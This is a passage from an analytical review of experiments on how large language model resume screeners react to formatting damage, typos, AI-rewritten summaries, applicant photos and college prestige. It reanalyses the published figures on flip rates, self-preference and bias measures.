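| Mistral-7B-v0.3, raw | 0.644 | 41.4% | 0.630 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, chat | 0.551 | 28.5% | 0.762 |
| Gemma-2-2B, chat | 0.576 | 45.6% | 0.590 |

A model's validity, meaning how well it finds the stronger candidate, is a poor guide to its stability. Llama-3.1-8B with a chat prompt had the highest validity but still changed 29.6% of its decisions. Mistral-7B had the next highest and changed 41.4%. Llama-3.2-3B changed its decisions slightly less often than Llama-3.1-8B, but its validity was barely better than that of the keyword formulas.

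The validity figures appear to pool all five forms of resume, because about 200 of the pairs are unequal and no whole number of correct answers out of 200 rounds to 0.781. The table therefore doesn't show whether the rewrites made the models less accurate or only changed which pairs they got wrong.

The two keyword formulas were stable partly because the rewrites kept some phrases unchanged. A rewrite that replaced "payroll" with "staff remuneration" could have made them much less stable. The formulas also ignore word order, so shuffling the lines of a resume hardly affects them.

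### Raw prompts and chat templates

Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends. A chat template puts those markers around the prompt, while a raw prompt leaves them out and has the model continue the text. Employers who use a chat model through an ordinary interface get the template automatically, so results from raw prompts could have made the models look worse than they would be in use. Chen and Xiao tested three models with and without the template.

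| Model | Validity, raw | Validity, chat | Flip rate, raw | Flip rate, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.622 | 0.781 | 35.7% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.321 | 0.551 | 36.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.287 | 0.576 | 36.3% | 45.6% |

The template improved validity for all three models and made both Llama models more stable. Gemma's validity doubled, but its flip rate also rose. Ties probably explain both changes. A tie counts as a failure, so Gemma's raw validity of 0.287, far below one half, probably means it gave many candidates the same score rather than preferring the weaker ones. Once the template spread the scores out, more of the stronger candidates came out ahead, but there were also more narrow leads that a rewrite could overturn. Chen and Xiao don't publish tie rates, so this is a guess.

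The results for Qwen, Phi and Mistral come only from raw prompts, so Mistral's 41.4% may be partly due to a prompt format that few employers would use. Gemma's result, however, is a reason not to assume that the template would have lowered that figure.

### How many flips are reversals?

Chen and Xiao write that Llama-3.1-8B "reverses" 29.6% of decisions, but their formula counts a flip whenever candidate A moves between scoring above, below or level with candidate B. If A leads by one point in the original format and the two tie after the rewrite, that counts as much as B overtaking A.

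The tau column gives an idea of how much this matters. If there were no ties, every flip would be a reversal, and the two measures would be linked exactly:

$$\tau = 1 - 2 \times \text{flip rate}$$

Llama's flip rate of 29.6% would then give a tau of about 0.41, but the table has 0.755. A tau that high corresponds to about 12% of pairs changing order. For Mistral, tau corresponds to about 18% of pairs changing order, against a flip rate of 41.4%. The exact numbers depend on how Chen and Xiao treated ties when calculating tau, which they don't explain. But so large a gap is hard to explain unless more than half of the flips were pairs moving into or out of a tie.

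A model that sometimes scores two equal candidates a point apart can still make one of them miss the last interview slot, but it is much less alarming than a model that reverses three in ten decisions.

The same-tier pairs, a fifth of the comparisons, also inflate the total. Chen and Xiao required these pairs to match exactly in skills, tasks and years of experience, so they have no right order. If a model ordered them by chance, half would flip, adding ten percentage points to the total. But even if all 200 same-tier comparisons flipped, 96 of Llama's 296 flips would have to come from the 800 comparisons between unequal candidates, or 12% of those comparisons. The same calculation gives 27% for Mistral. So the models did change their treatment of candidates who differed, at least by moving them into or out of a tie.

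Nobody can tell from the published figures how much of this the rewriting caused, because Chen and Xiao report neither repeat scores for unchanged resumes nor the temperature they used. Nearly all of the effect would remain if the noise floor were 5%, but most of Llama's would disappear if it were 25%.

### Which rewrites matter most

For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and Xiao break the flips down by type of rewrite. With 250 comparisons for each, the percentages convert neatly to counts:

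| Rewrite | Flips out of 250 | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Layout damage | 118 | 47.2% |
| AI polish | 101 | 40.4% |
| Structure | 95 | 38.0% |
| Verbosity | 63 | 25.2% |

The difference between AI polish and structure is too small to mean anything. Layout damage caused nearly twice as many flips as verbosity. This makes sense because padding leaves every original sentence intact, while scrambled lines can separate an achievement from the job it belongs to. Chen and Xiao offer the breakdown only as an illustration, since Qwen was not clearly better than the keyword formulas at picking the stronger candidate. A different change might well affect another model most.

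If the order holds for better models, employers could fix the largest part of the problem without changing the model, because they can see what the extraction software has done to a two-column PDF and applicants can't. The 40.4% figure for AI polish doesn't show whether models favour text that models wrote, because the experiment records whether decisions changed but not in whose favour.

### Larger models

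The six models in this experiment date from 2024 and have at most eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Their size matters because an experiment by Castleman and colleagues suggests that larger models handle rewording far better.

The researchers took one resume, reworded it without changing the qualifications, and added a different signal of race or gender to each copy. The table gives each model's discriminant validity, the share of these equally qualified pairs in which it correctly abstained. The last column uses real resumes posted on Reddit, which the researchers adjusted to fit the job.

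| Model | Software engineer | Nurse practitioner | Software engineer, from real resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 23% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 84% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Llama 3.1 8B performed best in Chen and Xiao's test but by far the worst here. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never chose between resumes that differed in both wording and a demographic signal, so wording alone must have had little effect on it, unless the two influences cancelled out.

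Side-by-side comparison lets a model detect that two resumes contain the same facts, but many screeners score one resume at a time. A model that judges two candidates equal side by side might still score them 78 and 74 in separate requests. Correct abstentions can also reflect a general tendency to abstain. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal software-engineering pairs, but also on 26% of the pairs in which one candidate was better.

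These stronger models date from 2025, and Castleman and colleagues changed only the wording. No published experiment appears to vary layout alone on the frontier models of 2026, though given the trend in the table, it is reasonable to expect flip rates well below Chen and Xiao's.

### Line breaks and typos in embedding retrieval

Embedding retrieval is also sensitive to layout. Seshadri and colleagues tested four embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral, with 154 job postings and 1,700 resumes. A model generated 525 of the resumes, and the other 1,175 came from a public dataset on Kaggle.

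The researchers changed the resumes in two ways that left the facts intact. One replaced every line break with a space, so that headings and bullet points ran together. The other introduced typos by replacing ten random characters with ones from neighbouring keys. The researchers expected little effect from either change, because embedding models learn from messy web text and these models had not been trained to prefer tidy resumes.

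Removing the line breaks had a large effect. The table shows how many resumes, on average, dropped out of the top ranks, with the researchers' name swaps for comparison.

| Change | Generated resumes | Kaggle resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks become spaces | 28.0% | 15.4% |
| Name suggests a different gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Name suggests a different race | 31.7% | 25.4% |

Removing line breaks hurt the generated resumes almost as much as changing the name did, but it hurt the Kaggle resumes much less. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the difference to the generated resumes having neat sections, while the Kaggle ones were already untidy. Typos also caused resumes to be excluded, though for most of the models less often than spacing changes did.

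Mistral's embedding model was affected most. Removing only the line breaks dropped 72.8% of resumes from its top five. Changing a man's name to a woman's dropped 63.3% from its top five, and changing a woman's name to a man's dropped 27.9%.

These percentages apply when one applicant's resume loses its line breaks and the others keep theirs. If an employer's software stripped the line breaks from every resume, the rankings would probably change less. The applicant most at risk is probably someone whose file is processed differently from the others, such as a scanned page among ordinary PDFs.

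An employer who uses embeddings to cut thousands of applicants to a few hundred would lose fewer people because of resume spacing than you would expect from the top-five figure. Adding a keyword search would recover some of the applicants it lost.

### Resumes that models read as images

Vision language models can read an image of the page without first extracting its text, so fonts, white space and photographs are part of their input. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) produced 60,884 synthetic resumes for five occupations in three formats: plain text, an image of the page, and an image with a photo of the applicant.

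They were studying gender and race, and they don't report whether the images scored higher or lower than the text. The experiment can show whether the format changes the gap between groups, but not whether one layout beats another, because all the resumes follow a single template. Only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, read both text and images, and the prompt was the same apart from the format of the resume. The table gives its estimated gender gap on a scale of 0 to 100. Positive numbers favour men, and an asterisk marks an estimate that is not clearly different from zero.

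| Occupation | Text | Image | Image with photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | +1.1 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Construction labourers | −2.8 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| School teachers | −0.3 | +0.2\* | +0.2 |
| Registered nurses | +0.6 | +0.1\* | +0.4 |
| Software developers | +0.7 | +0.3\* | +0.5 |

For construction labourers, the model favoured women by 2.8 points when it read resumes as text and men by 0.6 points when it read the same resumes as images. Most of the other gaps are small in every format. But an employer who audited the model on text and then switched to images would be wrong about which gender it favoured for construction jobs.

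Adding a photo changes a resume's format, but it also shows the model what the applicant looks like. Yu and colleagues measured how photos changed the "direct" effect of gender, the part of the gender gap that remains after they account for education, experience, name and address. Adding a photo noticeably increased this effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was in InternVL2-8B, a small open model, whose direct effect for construction labourers rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points in favour of men.

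However, the photo reduced the estimated direct effect of gender in eight of the 20 combinations of model and occupation. The measure is also somewhat imprecise. Without a photo, only details such as the first name reveal gender on these resumes, and the analysis sorts first names into broad groups (typically male, typically female or neutral, with a similar grouping by age). The "direct" effect therefore probably includes some of the influence of names. Still, 7.4 points is far too large an effect to attribute to names alone, and employers can easily fix the problem by removing the photo.

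### How recruiters react to typos and layout

Human recruiters also respond to presentation. In *Costly mistakes*, Sterkens, Caers and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people in Flanders with recent hiring experience to judge three fictitious graduates each. The resumes contained zero, two or five spelling errors, and the jobs ranged from production worker to air traffic controller. Recruiters rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that they would invite the applicant to an interview.

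Two errors lowered the rating by 0.73 points and five lowered it by 1.85, which the researchers express as drops of 7.3 and 18.5 percentage points in the probability of an interview. The penalty for two errors was about as large as the benefit of listing volunteer work. Five errors had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied, including graduating with honours.

The true effect may be smaller than Sterkens and colleagues estimated, because they kept only participants who said, when asked near the end, that the applicants had differed in their care with language. This removed people who hadn't noticed the errors and so couldn't have penalised them. An earlier French experiment that they review found a penalty only among recruiters who could spell well themselves.

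Spelling errors may be more than a surface feature, since the recruiters evidently took them as evidence about the person. Lower opinions of the applicant's mental abilities accounted for about a third of the penalty, and lower opinions of their conscientiousness and interpersonal skills for another fifth. The penalty for two errors was the same whether or not the job required much writing, and the penalty for five was only somewhat larger in jobs that did. Recruiters therefore seem to treat a typo as a sign of general quality, not only of writing ability. The experiment doesn't test whether they are right.

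Layout can matter just as much to people. BI Norwegian Business School's *Thumbs down for creative résumés* describes an experiment by Arnulf, Tegner and Larssen that used a real job advertisement and twelve candidates. Each candidate had three resumes with the same content: a formal one on white paper, one on pastel paper and a "creative" one. Ninety people assessed them, half of them experienced in recruitment and half students. The same candidate was almost twice as likely to be offered an interview with the formal version as with the creative one, and coloured paper also lowered the chances. The professionals were only slightly better than the students at telling good candidates from bad.

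As a remedy, Arnulf suggested comparing all candidates in a neutral digital format. A screener that receives plain text comes close to this, unless extraction damaged the text.

None of these studies allows a fair comparison between people and models, because the experiments with recruiters measure average ratings or chances of an interview, while Chen and Xiao count changed decisions and Seshadri and colleagues count resumes that leave the top ranks. Still, the recruiters' penalty of 18.5 points for five misspelled words suggests that presentation would matter even if a recruiter replaced an LLM screener. Applicants can at least predict that penalty and avoid it by proofreading. Chen and Xiao's results don't give applicants such guidance, since the rate at which decisions change doesn't show which version of a resume does better.

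Ignoring wording completely may not be the right goal. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, ran a field experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. The treatment group received software that helped them write their resumes but did not generate text. Their resumes had fewer errors and were easier to read, and employers hired them 8% more often, at wages 10% higher. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that employers were less satisfied, as they would have been if clumsy writing were a reliable sign of a poor worker and the software had hidden it. They argue that clearer writing made it easier for employers to see what the applicants could do.

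The same could be true of a model. A resume with its lines out of order is harder to interpret, so a somewhat lower score may reflect reasonable uncertainty about which achievement belongs to which job. But rewriting bullet points as equally clear sentences flipped 38% of Qwen's decisions, and such uncertainty can't justify those changes.

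## Resumes rewritten by a language model

Many applicants now ask a chatbot to write or polish their resumes, and the employer's screener may run on the same model. The AI-polish rewrites that Chen and Xiao tested changed many decisions, but the share of decisions that changed doesn't show whether the polish helped. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that large models almost always chose their own text over a person's. It is much less certain that this is self-preference, meaning that a model rates its own text above equivalent text by people or other models.

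### How the rewriting worked

Xu and colleagues used resumes from LiveCareer, a resume-building site. Jobseekers in 24 occupations had written them before LLMs were common. The researchers changed only the executive summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves. For each of 2,245 resumes, they deleted the summary, gave the rest to a model and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. That range roughly matches the middle half of the human summaries, which limits the influence of length. Nine models wrote summaries, from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with one billion parameters.

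Each model then compared two summaries of the same person, shown in random order. The model had written one, and the applicant or another model had written the other. The prompt presented them as two candidates' resumes, and the model had to choose the stronger one by answering A or B, with no option for a tie. The model received no job description and nothing else from the resume.

Leaving out the rest of the resume matters because the two summaries often contain different facts. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the applicant writes that they want a customer-service job and are friendly, analytical and good at resolving network problems. GPT-4o's version omits the network problems but adds a degree from Ohio State University, fluency in English and Twi, recognition for customer satisfaction, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. An evaluator may have chosen GPT-4o's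 version because it contained more evidence. A screener that read the whole resume would have seen most of those facts whichever summary it was given.

### Two definitions of self-preference

The first measure, statistical parity, compares how often the evaluator selects its own text with how often it selects the alternative. Let $S$ be 1 for a summary that the evaluator wrote and 0 for any other, and let $Y'$ be 1 for the summary it selects:

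$$\text{SP} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0)$$

The second measure, equal opportunity, counts only summaries that really are the better of their pair, which Xu and colleagues write as $Y=1$:

$$\text{EO} = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=1)$$

Suppose a screener judges 100 pairs, and people consider the model's summary better in 60 of them and the applicant's better in 40.

| Screener's choice | Model's summary is better | Applicant's summary is better |
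|---|---|---|
| Model's summary | 57 | 30 |
| Applicant's summary | 3 | 10 |

The screener selects its own text 87 times and the applicant's 13 times, so the statistical parity gap is 74 points. It selects the better text in 57 of the 60 pairs where its own is better (95%), but in only 10 of the 40 where the applicant's is better (25%), so the equal opportunity gap is 70 points. A screener whose choices matched people's on every pair would have a statistical parity gap of 20 points and an equal opportunity gap of zero.

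Nobody can observe quality directly, so Xu and colleagues estimated the second measure in two ways. One was a regression that controls for features of the text, such as word count, long words, emotional tone, pronouns and the similarity of the summary to the rest of the resume. The weight on authorship, $\beta_1$, then converts into a gap:

$$\frac{e^{\beta_1}}{1+e^{\beta_1}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_1}}$$

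GPT-4o's weight of 2.305 gives 0.91 − 0.09, or 82 points.

### Preference over human text

The first column of results shows how often each model chose its own summary over the applicant's, as reported in an earlier version of the paper by Xu and colleagues. The next column shows the gap after the controls. The last column comes from a check in which the models revised the applicant's summary instead of writing a new one, and the published weights were converted by the same formula.

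| Evaluator | Chose its own text | Gap after controls, new summary | Gap after controls, revised summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 98.0% | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.8% | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.8% | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.0% | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.4% | −1 | −6 |

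The controls are weaker than the phrase "content quality" suggests, because counts of pronouns and long words don't show whether a summary mentions a degree. The results also depend on the choice of controls. Xu and colleagues reported a range of 68% to 92% in a conference abstract, 68% to 88% for the larger models in an earlier manuscript, and 67% to 82% in the current manuscript. The models' choices appear to have stayed the same between the two manuscripts while the controls changed.

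The revision check is more convincing and closer to what many applicants do. The prompt told the models to keep every claim and add none. GPT-4o's gap fell from 82 to 49 points, which suggests that extra facts explained a good part of its original preference, though revisions also keep more of the applicant's phrasing, which may account for some of the drop. The models didn't follow the instruction perfectly. Two revisions changed one applicant's "emphasis in personnel and process management" to "specializing in" it, a slightly stronger claim.

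For the other estimate of quality, 18 people compared summaries, three for each of six combinations of summary writers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B chose their own summary over the applicant's even when people preferred the applicant's. This result adds little evidence, because each comparison had only 30 pairs and a model that chooses its own text about 98% of the time will almost always disagree with people who prefer the other text. The tasks also differed. People could open the original resume and had to pick the summary that represented it more effectively, while the models had to pick the stronger candidate.

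### Preference over other models' text

If models favoured their own writing because it was their own, they would also favour it over other models' writing. The results are mixed. An asterisk marks a gap that is not clearly different from zero.

| Evaluator | Rival author | Chose its own text | Gap after controls, new summary | Gap after controls, revised summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | 63.8% | +12 | +23 |
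| DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | −18 | −21 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 72.5% | +5\* | −25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 | 46.6% | +2\* | +6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 50.8% | −3\* | +33 |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's new summaries over its own 69.5% of the time, while DeepSeek chose them over GPT-4o's 63.8% of the time. So although GPT-4o had the strongest preference for its own text over human text, it had no general preference for its own text. Of the three models, only DeepSeek consistently preferred its own text, and its gaps were far smaller than the 72-point gap against human text.

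The experiment did not compare another model's summary with the applicant's, so it cannot show whether GPT-4o favours its own text in particular. If GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek's text over a person's 98% of the time, its own authorship would explain almost none of the preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same point about LLM judges in general. It defines self-preference as the excess probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model, and uses a model of similar ability as the baseline.

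### Simulated shortlists in 24 occupations

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. In each run, they entered five candidates from one occupation twice each, once with the applicant's summary and once with the evaluator's. The evaluator saw the ten summaries and chose four. They did this 30 times per occupation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. An evaluator with no preference would choose two of each kind on average.

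The paper reports that applicants who used the evaluator's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gaps were largest in sales and accounting and smallest in automobile and agriculture. But the paper's chart plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage, so these are gaps in percentage points. If the percentages are shares of the four shortlist places, "23% to 60% more likely" understates the simulated effect. A 60-point gap would mean that the model's summaries took 80% of the places and the applicants' own took 20%, which makes the model's summaries four times as likely to succeed. A 23-point gap would make them 1.6 times as likely.

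However, the simulation probably overstates what would happen in a real screening. The evaluator still had only the summaries, and its instructions were to pick the best fit "for the role", with no role specified. A real screener would also have the work history and a job description.

### Better text, familiar text or recognition?

These choices have at least three possible explanations. The model's summary may be better because it contains more relevant facts or presents them more clearly. It may be more predictable to the evaluator because models write in similar ways, and evaluators may score predictable text more highly. Or the evaluator may recognise its own output and favour it for that reason.

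Randomizing the order of the summaries rules out a simple preference for whichever comes first, and the word limit rules out most of the effect of length. The revision check removes most of the difference in facts. These controls can't separate a preference for clearer prose from a preference for familiar prose, because the models' task in the revision check was to make the text clearer. The regression can't separate them either, since features such as tone and word length could affect both clarity and familiarity.

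Evidence from outside hiring supports each explanation to some extent. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. It also cites work showing that judges prefer text from their own model family even when they use a rubric. Xu and colleagues favour recognition, citing experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which models that were better at identifying their own output also preferred it more strongly. But quality can produce the same pattern. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the model Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its ratings of its own and others' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After controls for quality, the ten judges showed no significant self-preference overall.

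### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies they designed to disrupt recognition. The first was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the resumes, and to focus only on the quality of the content. The second was a majority vote among the evaluator and the two smallest Llama models, which had shown little self-preference. The table gives the gap against human text after controls, in points.

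| Remedy | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Majority vote | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The instruction greatly reduced Llama's preference, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept most of theirs. Llama's change is poor evidence that it had recognized who wrote the text, since telling a model to focus on content could make it rely less on polish regardless of the author.

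The vote reduced the gap more, but perhaps for a bad reason. Suppose the main evaluator always picks its own text and the other two voters flip coins. The evaluator loses only when both coins go against it, so its text wins 75% of the time. The statistical parity gap falls from 100 points to 50, although nobody's judgement has improved. The same coins would do serious damage when one candidate really is better. If the main evaluator picks the better candidate 95% of the time, the panel does so with probability

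$$0.95 \times 0.75 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 72.5\%$$

The small Llama models may do better than chance, but Xu and colleagues tested the remedies only on pairs of resumes that describe the same person. Before adopting the vote, an employer should check how well its choices predict an outcome such as job performance.

### Writing help and human employers

Experiments with human employers can test whether better writing helps when the judge has no reason to favor its style. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, the field experiment described earlier, randomly gave half of its 480,948 jobseekers software that underlined mistakes and suggested corrections. The jobseekers signed up in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

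The help raised the share of jobseekers hired within a month from about 3.1% to 3.3%, the 8% relative increase mentioned earlier. Employers privately rated the workers 8.84 out of 10 on average with the help and 8.835 without it. This supports the researchers' view that the help didn't hide weak workers, although the experiment could reliably detect only a decline of at least 0.2 standard deviations among the additional hires.

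The treated jobseekers didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the improved text is the most likely reason for the extra hires. An evaluator that prefers a polished summary could be responding to the same improvement. But the experiment can't show how much clarity would contribute to a 98% selection rate, because the software made far smaller changes than a model that writes the whole summary. It raised the share of correctly spelled words by only about 0.1 percentage points, mostly among the weaker spellers.

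Employers may also learn less about applicants from good writing once anyone can generate it. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of Freelancer.com data by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI writing led employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often.

### Newer models and cover letters

The closest test on newer models, the main experiment by Pagan and colleagues, uses cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 real CVs for each of ten jobs. Nine of them, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, also scored the applications from 1 to 10. They scored each application four times, with the CV alone, the letter alone and both together.

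When the evaluators saw both documents, their preferences for particular writers were small. The table covers the three evaluators with the strongest self-preference. It shows how far each scored its own letters above its average for the same candidate, and how far all nine evaluators scored those same letters above their averages.

| Writer | Its own rating | Average of all nine evaluators | Difference |
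|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.22 | +0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.19 | +0.12 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.14 | +0.12 | 0.02 |

Using the other evaluators as a baseline removed about half or more of the apparent self-preference for GPT-5-mini and Gemini, and nearly half for DeepSeek. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no self-preference. For comparison, the stronger half of the candidates scored 2.12 points above the weaker half.

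Pagan and colleagues also measured 20 features of the letters, including length, readability and similarity to the job advertisement. With both documents available, these features explained almost as much of the remaining variation in scores as the writer's identity did, so an unmeasured "writer fingerprint" could explain little more. But this analysis pools all nine evaluators, so it could miss a fingerprint that affects only how a model scores its own letters.

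The choice of writing model had a larger effect on shortlists. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 candidates each evaluator ranked highest on the CV alone letters written by one model, and gave the bottom 25 letters written by another. When the same model wrote for both groups, about two of the top 25 still lost their places. In the worst pairing, where the small Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the top group and DeepSeek V3.2 for the bottom group, 1.8 more lost theirs. For an applicant, avoiding a weak model therefore seems to matter more than using the same model as the employer.

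All the letters came from models, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer evaluators still rate machine-written text higher than a person's. It does show that evaluators favor one writer over another much less when they also see the CV. The best-liked writer's average advantage was 0.45 points in the letter-only test, and the largest advantage with the CV added was 0.12. Xu and colleagues did not give their evaluators the rest of the resume.

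## Swapping the name of the school

Replacing Carrow State with a famous university changes a fact on the resume, unlike polishing a sentence or adding a second column. Experiments can measure how much weight a screener gives the school's name, but working out how much weight the name should get requires data on how graduates perform.

### How employers respond to college names

Researchers tested human recruiters first. In *Discrimination in the credential society*, Gaddis asked whether a degree from a highly selective university helps Black and White applicants equally. According to the University of Michigan's summary, *African-Americans with ‘elite’ college degrees have little advantage in job market* (2015), an elite degree brought more responses from employers for both groups, but Black graduates of elite universities did only about as well as White graduates of less selective ones.

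Recruiters also distinguish between colleges without prestige. Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues (2016), in *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market*, applied to real vacancies with fictitious resumes. For business jobs, resumes with a bachelor's degree from a for-profit online college were 22% less likely to get a callback than those with one from a nonselective public college.

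*The Impact of University Prestige in the Employment Process* (Mihut, 2019) found that a university's prestige had almost no effect on callbacks. Mihut sent 2,400 applications to entry-level jobs in accounting and information technology in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each employer received one resume that matched the usual requirements well and one that matched them poorly. Mihut randomly assigned each resume either a high-ranked university or a lower-ranked one in the same country. The table gives the callback rates.

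| Resume | High-ranked university | Lower-ranked university |
|---|---|---|
| Good match | 19.2% | 19.0% |
| Poor match | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| All | 11.9% | 11.1% |

The university made no statistically significant difference to callbacks, while a well-matched resume was nearly five times as likely to get one as a poorly matched resume. The comparison of matches is rather extreme, since the poorly matched resume had a degree in the wrong subject. The overall gap between universities was 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1.7 to +3.4, so the experiment could have missed a relative advantage of up to 30%.

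The choice of universities may explain much of the disagreement with Gaddis. Mihut excluded Harvard, Stanford and Yale when choosing the high-ranked American university, and picked the lower-ranked one from institutions with a good national standing. Employers who ignore the difference between two such universities might still notice a Harvard degree.

### Four types of college and twelve models

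Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues at Megagon Labs ran the largest experiment on school names and LLM screeners, *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025). They took 400 real pairs of a job description and a resume, ten for each of 40 occupations. Half the pairs were good matches. They made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college, and had twelve models rate the match in every version from 1 to 10, which produced 384,000 scores.

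The colleges came from four groups: Ivy League universities such as Harvard and Yale, historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) such as Howard, women's colleges such as Wellesley, and lesser-known colleges such as Eastern Michigan University.

To decide whether a model was biased in an occupation, Iso and colleagues fitted a linear regression with L1 regularization, also called the lasso. An ordinary regression picks the weights that fit the scores best. The lasso adds a charge for every weight that differs from zero. In its usual form, it picks the weights that minimise

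$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(s_i-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

where $s_i$ is a score, $x_{ij}$ records whether cue $j$ is present, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the charge. The charge shrinks all the weights and reduces the smallest to exactly zero. In the simplest case, with standardised and unrelated cues and $\lambda$ at 0.02, a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.03 and a weight of 0.01 disappears. Iso and colleagues treated a cue as influential if its weight survived.

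By that count, education affected more occupations than gender or race did. The GPT models showed no clear gender or racial bias, and the later Llama models had lost most of theirs. But the number of occupations with an educational bias rose from 8 (20%) with Llama 3 to 16 (40%) with Llama 3.1.

The weights are tiny. Iso and colleagues averaged them over three groups of occupations, and the table gives the range of those averages in points on the ten-point scale. A positive number means the model scored these graduates above Ivy League graduates.

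| Model | Women's colleges | HBCUs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B | +0.060 to +0.222 | +0.094 to +0.463 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.017 to 0 | 0 to +0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.034 to −0.003 | 0 to +0.031 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | −0.008 to 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 to +0.010 | 0 |

Llama 3.1's largest average, 0.034, amounts to one point on one resume in 29. (Llama 1 has much larger weights, but it could barely tell a good match from a bad one.)

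A bias this small can still show up in 40% of occupations because the count treats a surviving weight of 0.003 the same as one of 0.3. Each occupation has 800 scores per model, enough for a small but regular difference to survive. The smallest difference that can survive depends on $\lambda$, which the paper does not report. Averaging can also hide larger effects. If one occupation in a group of 13 had a weight of 0.13 and the others had none, the average would be 0.01. The average could also be small if a model scored Ivy League graduates higher in some occupations and lower in others.

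So the doubling between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 shows that more occupations crossed a threshold, which might not matter to any applicant. It is also unclear whether the doubling is about prestige. Llama 3.1's averages for HBCUs are zero or slightly positive, so on average it did not prefer the Ivy League to them. Comparing Harvard with Eastern Michigan would isolate prestige best, but the published weights leave out the lesser-known colleges.

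The contrast with gender is also weaker than it seems. Several names are in the wrong list, with Joanna Ntiamoa and Blanca Toledo among the men and Benjamin Nyantakyi among the women. Mislabelled names would dilute any gender effect. Education also had three weights that could survive, one for each type of college compared with the Ivy League, while gender had one. And the prompt included an instruction to consider "educational background", so a model that took the college into account was arguably following instructions.

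### Prestige swaps on newer models

The newest models in that experiment date from 2024. In February 2026, Basu and Chakraborty ran their ICE-Guard tests on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, prestige swaps flipped 5.8% of decisions and name swaps flipped 2.2%. In hiring, where the model had to decide whether to recommend an interview, prestige swaps flipped 10.9% and name swaps flipped 2.7%.

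Basu and Chakraborty define prestige swaps as changes to institutional affiliations, journal rankings or expert qualifications. Their main example replaces a Harvard Medical School study with a community college study, which changes the source of some evidence rather than a person's degree. Their example for credentials replaces MIT with "State University", a placeholder that might make a resume look unfinished. The paper includes no hiring scenario for prestige, so the 10.9% may mix school names with other credentials.

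Finance accounts for a good part of the average. In finance, 22.6% of decisions flipped, and the paper's example changes the source of a stock recommendation from a top-rated JP Morgan analyst to a retail investor's blog. A careful investor might well trust one more than the other. Without finance, the average falls to 3.9% for prestige and 1.9% for names, so prestige is still about twice as influential.

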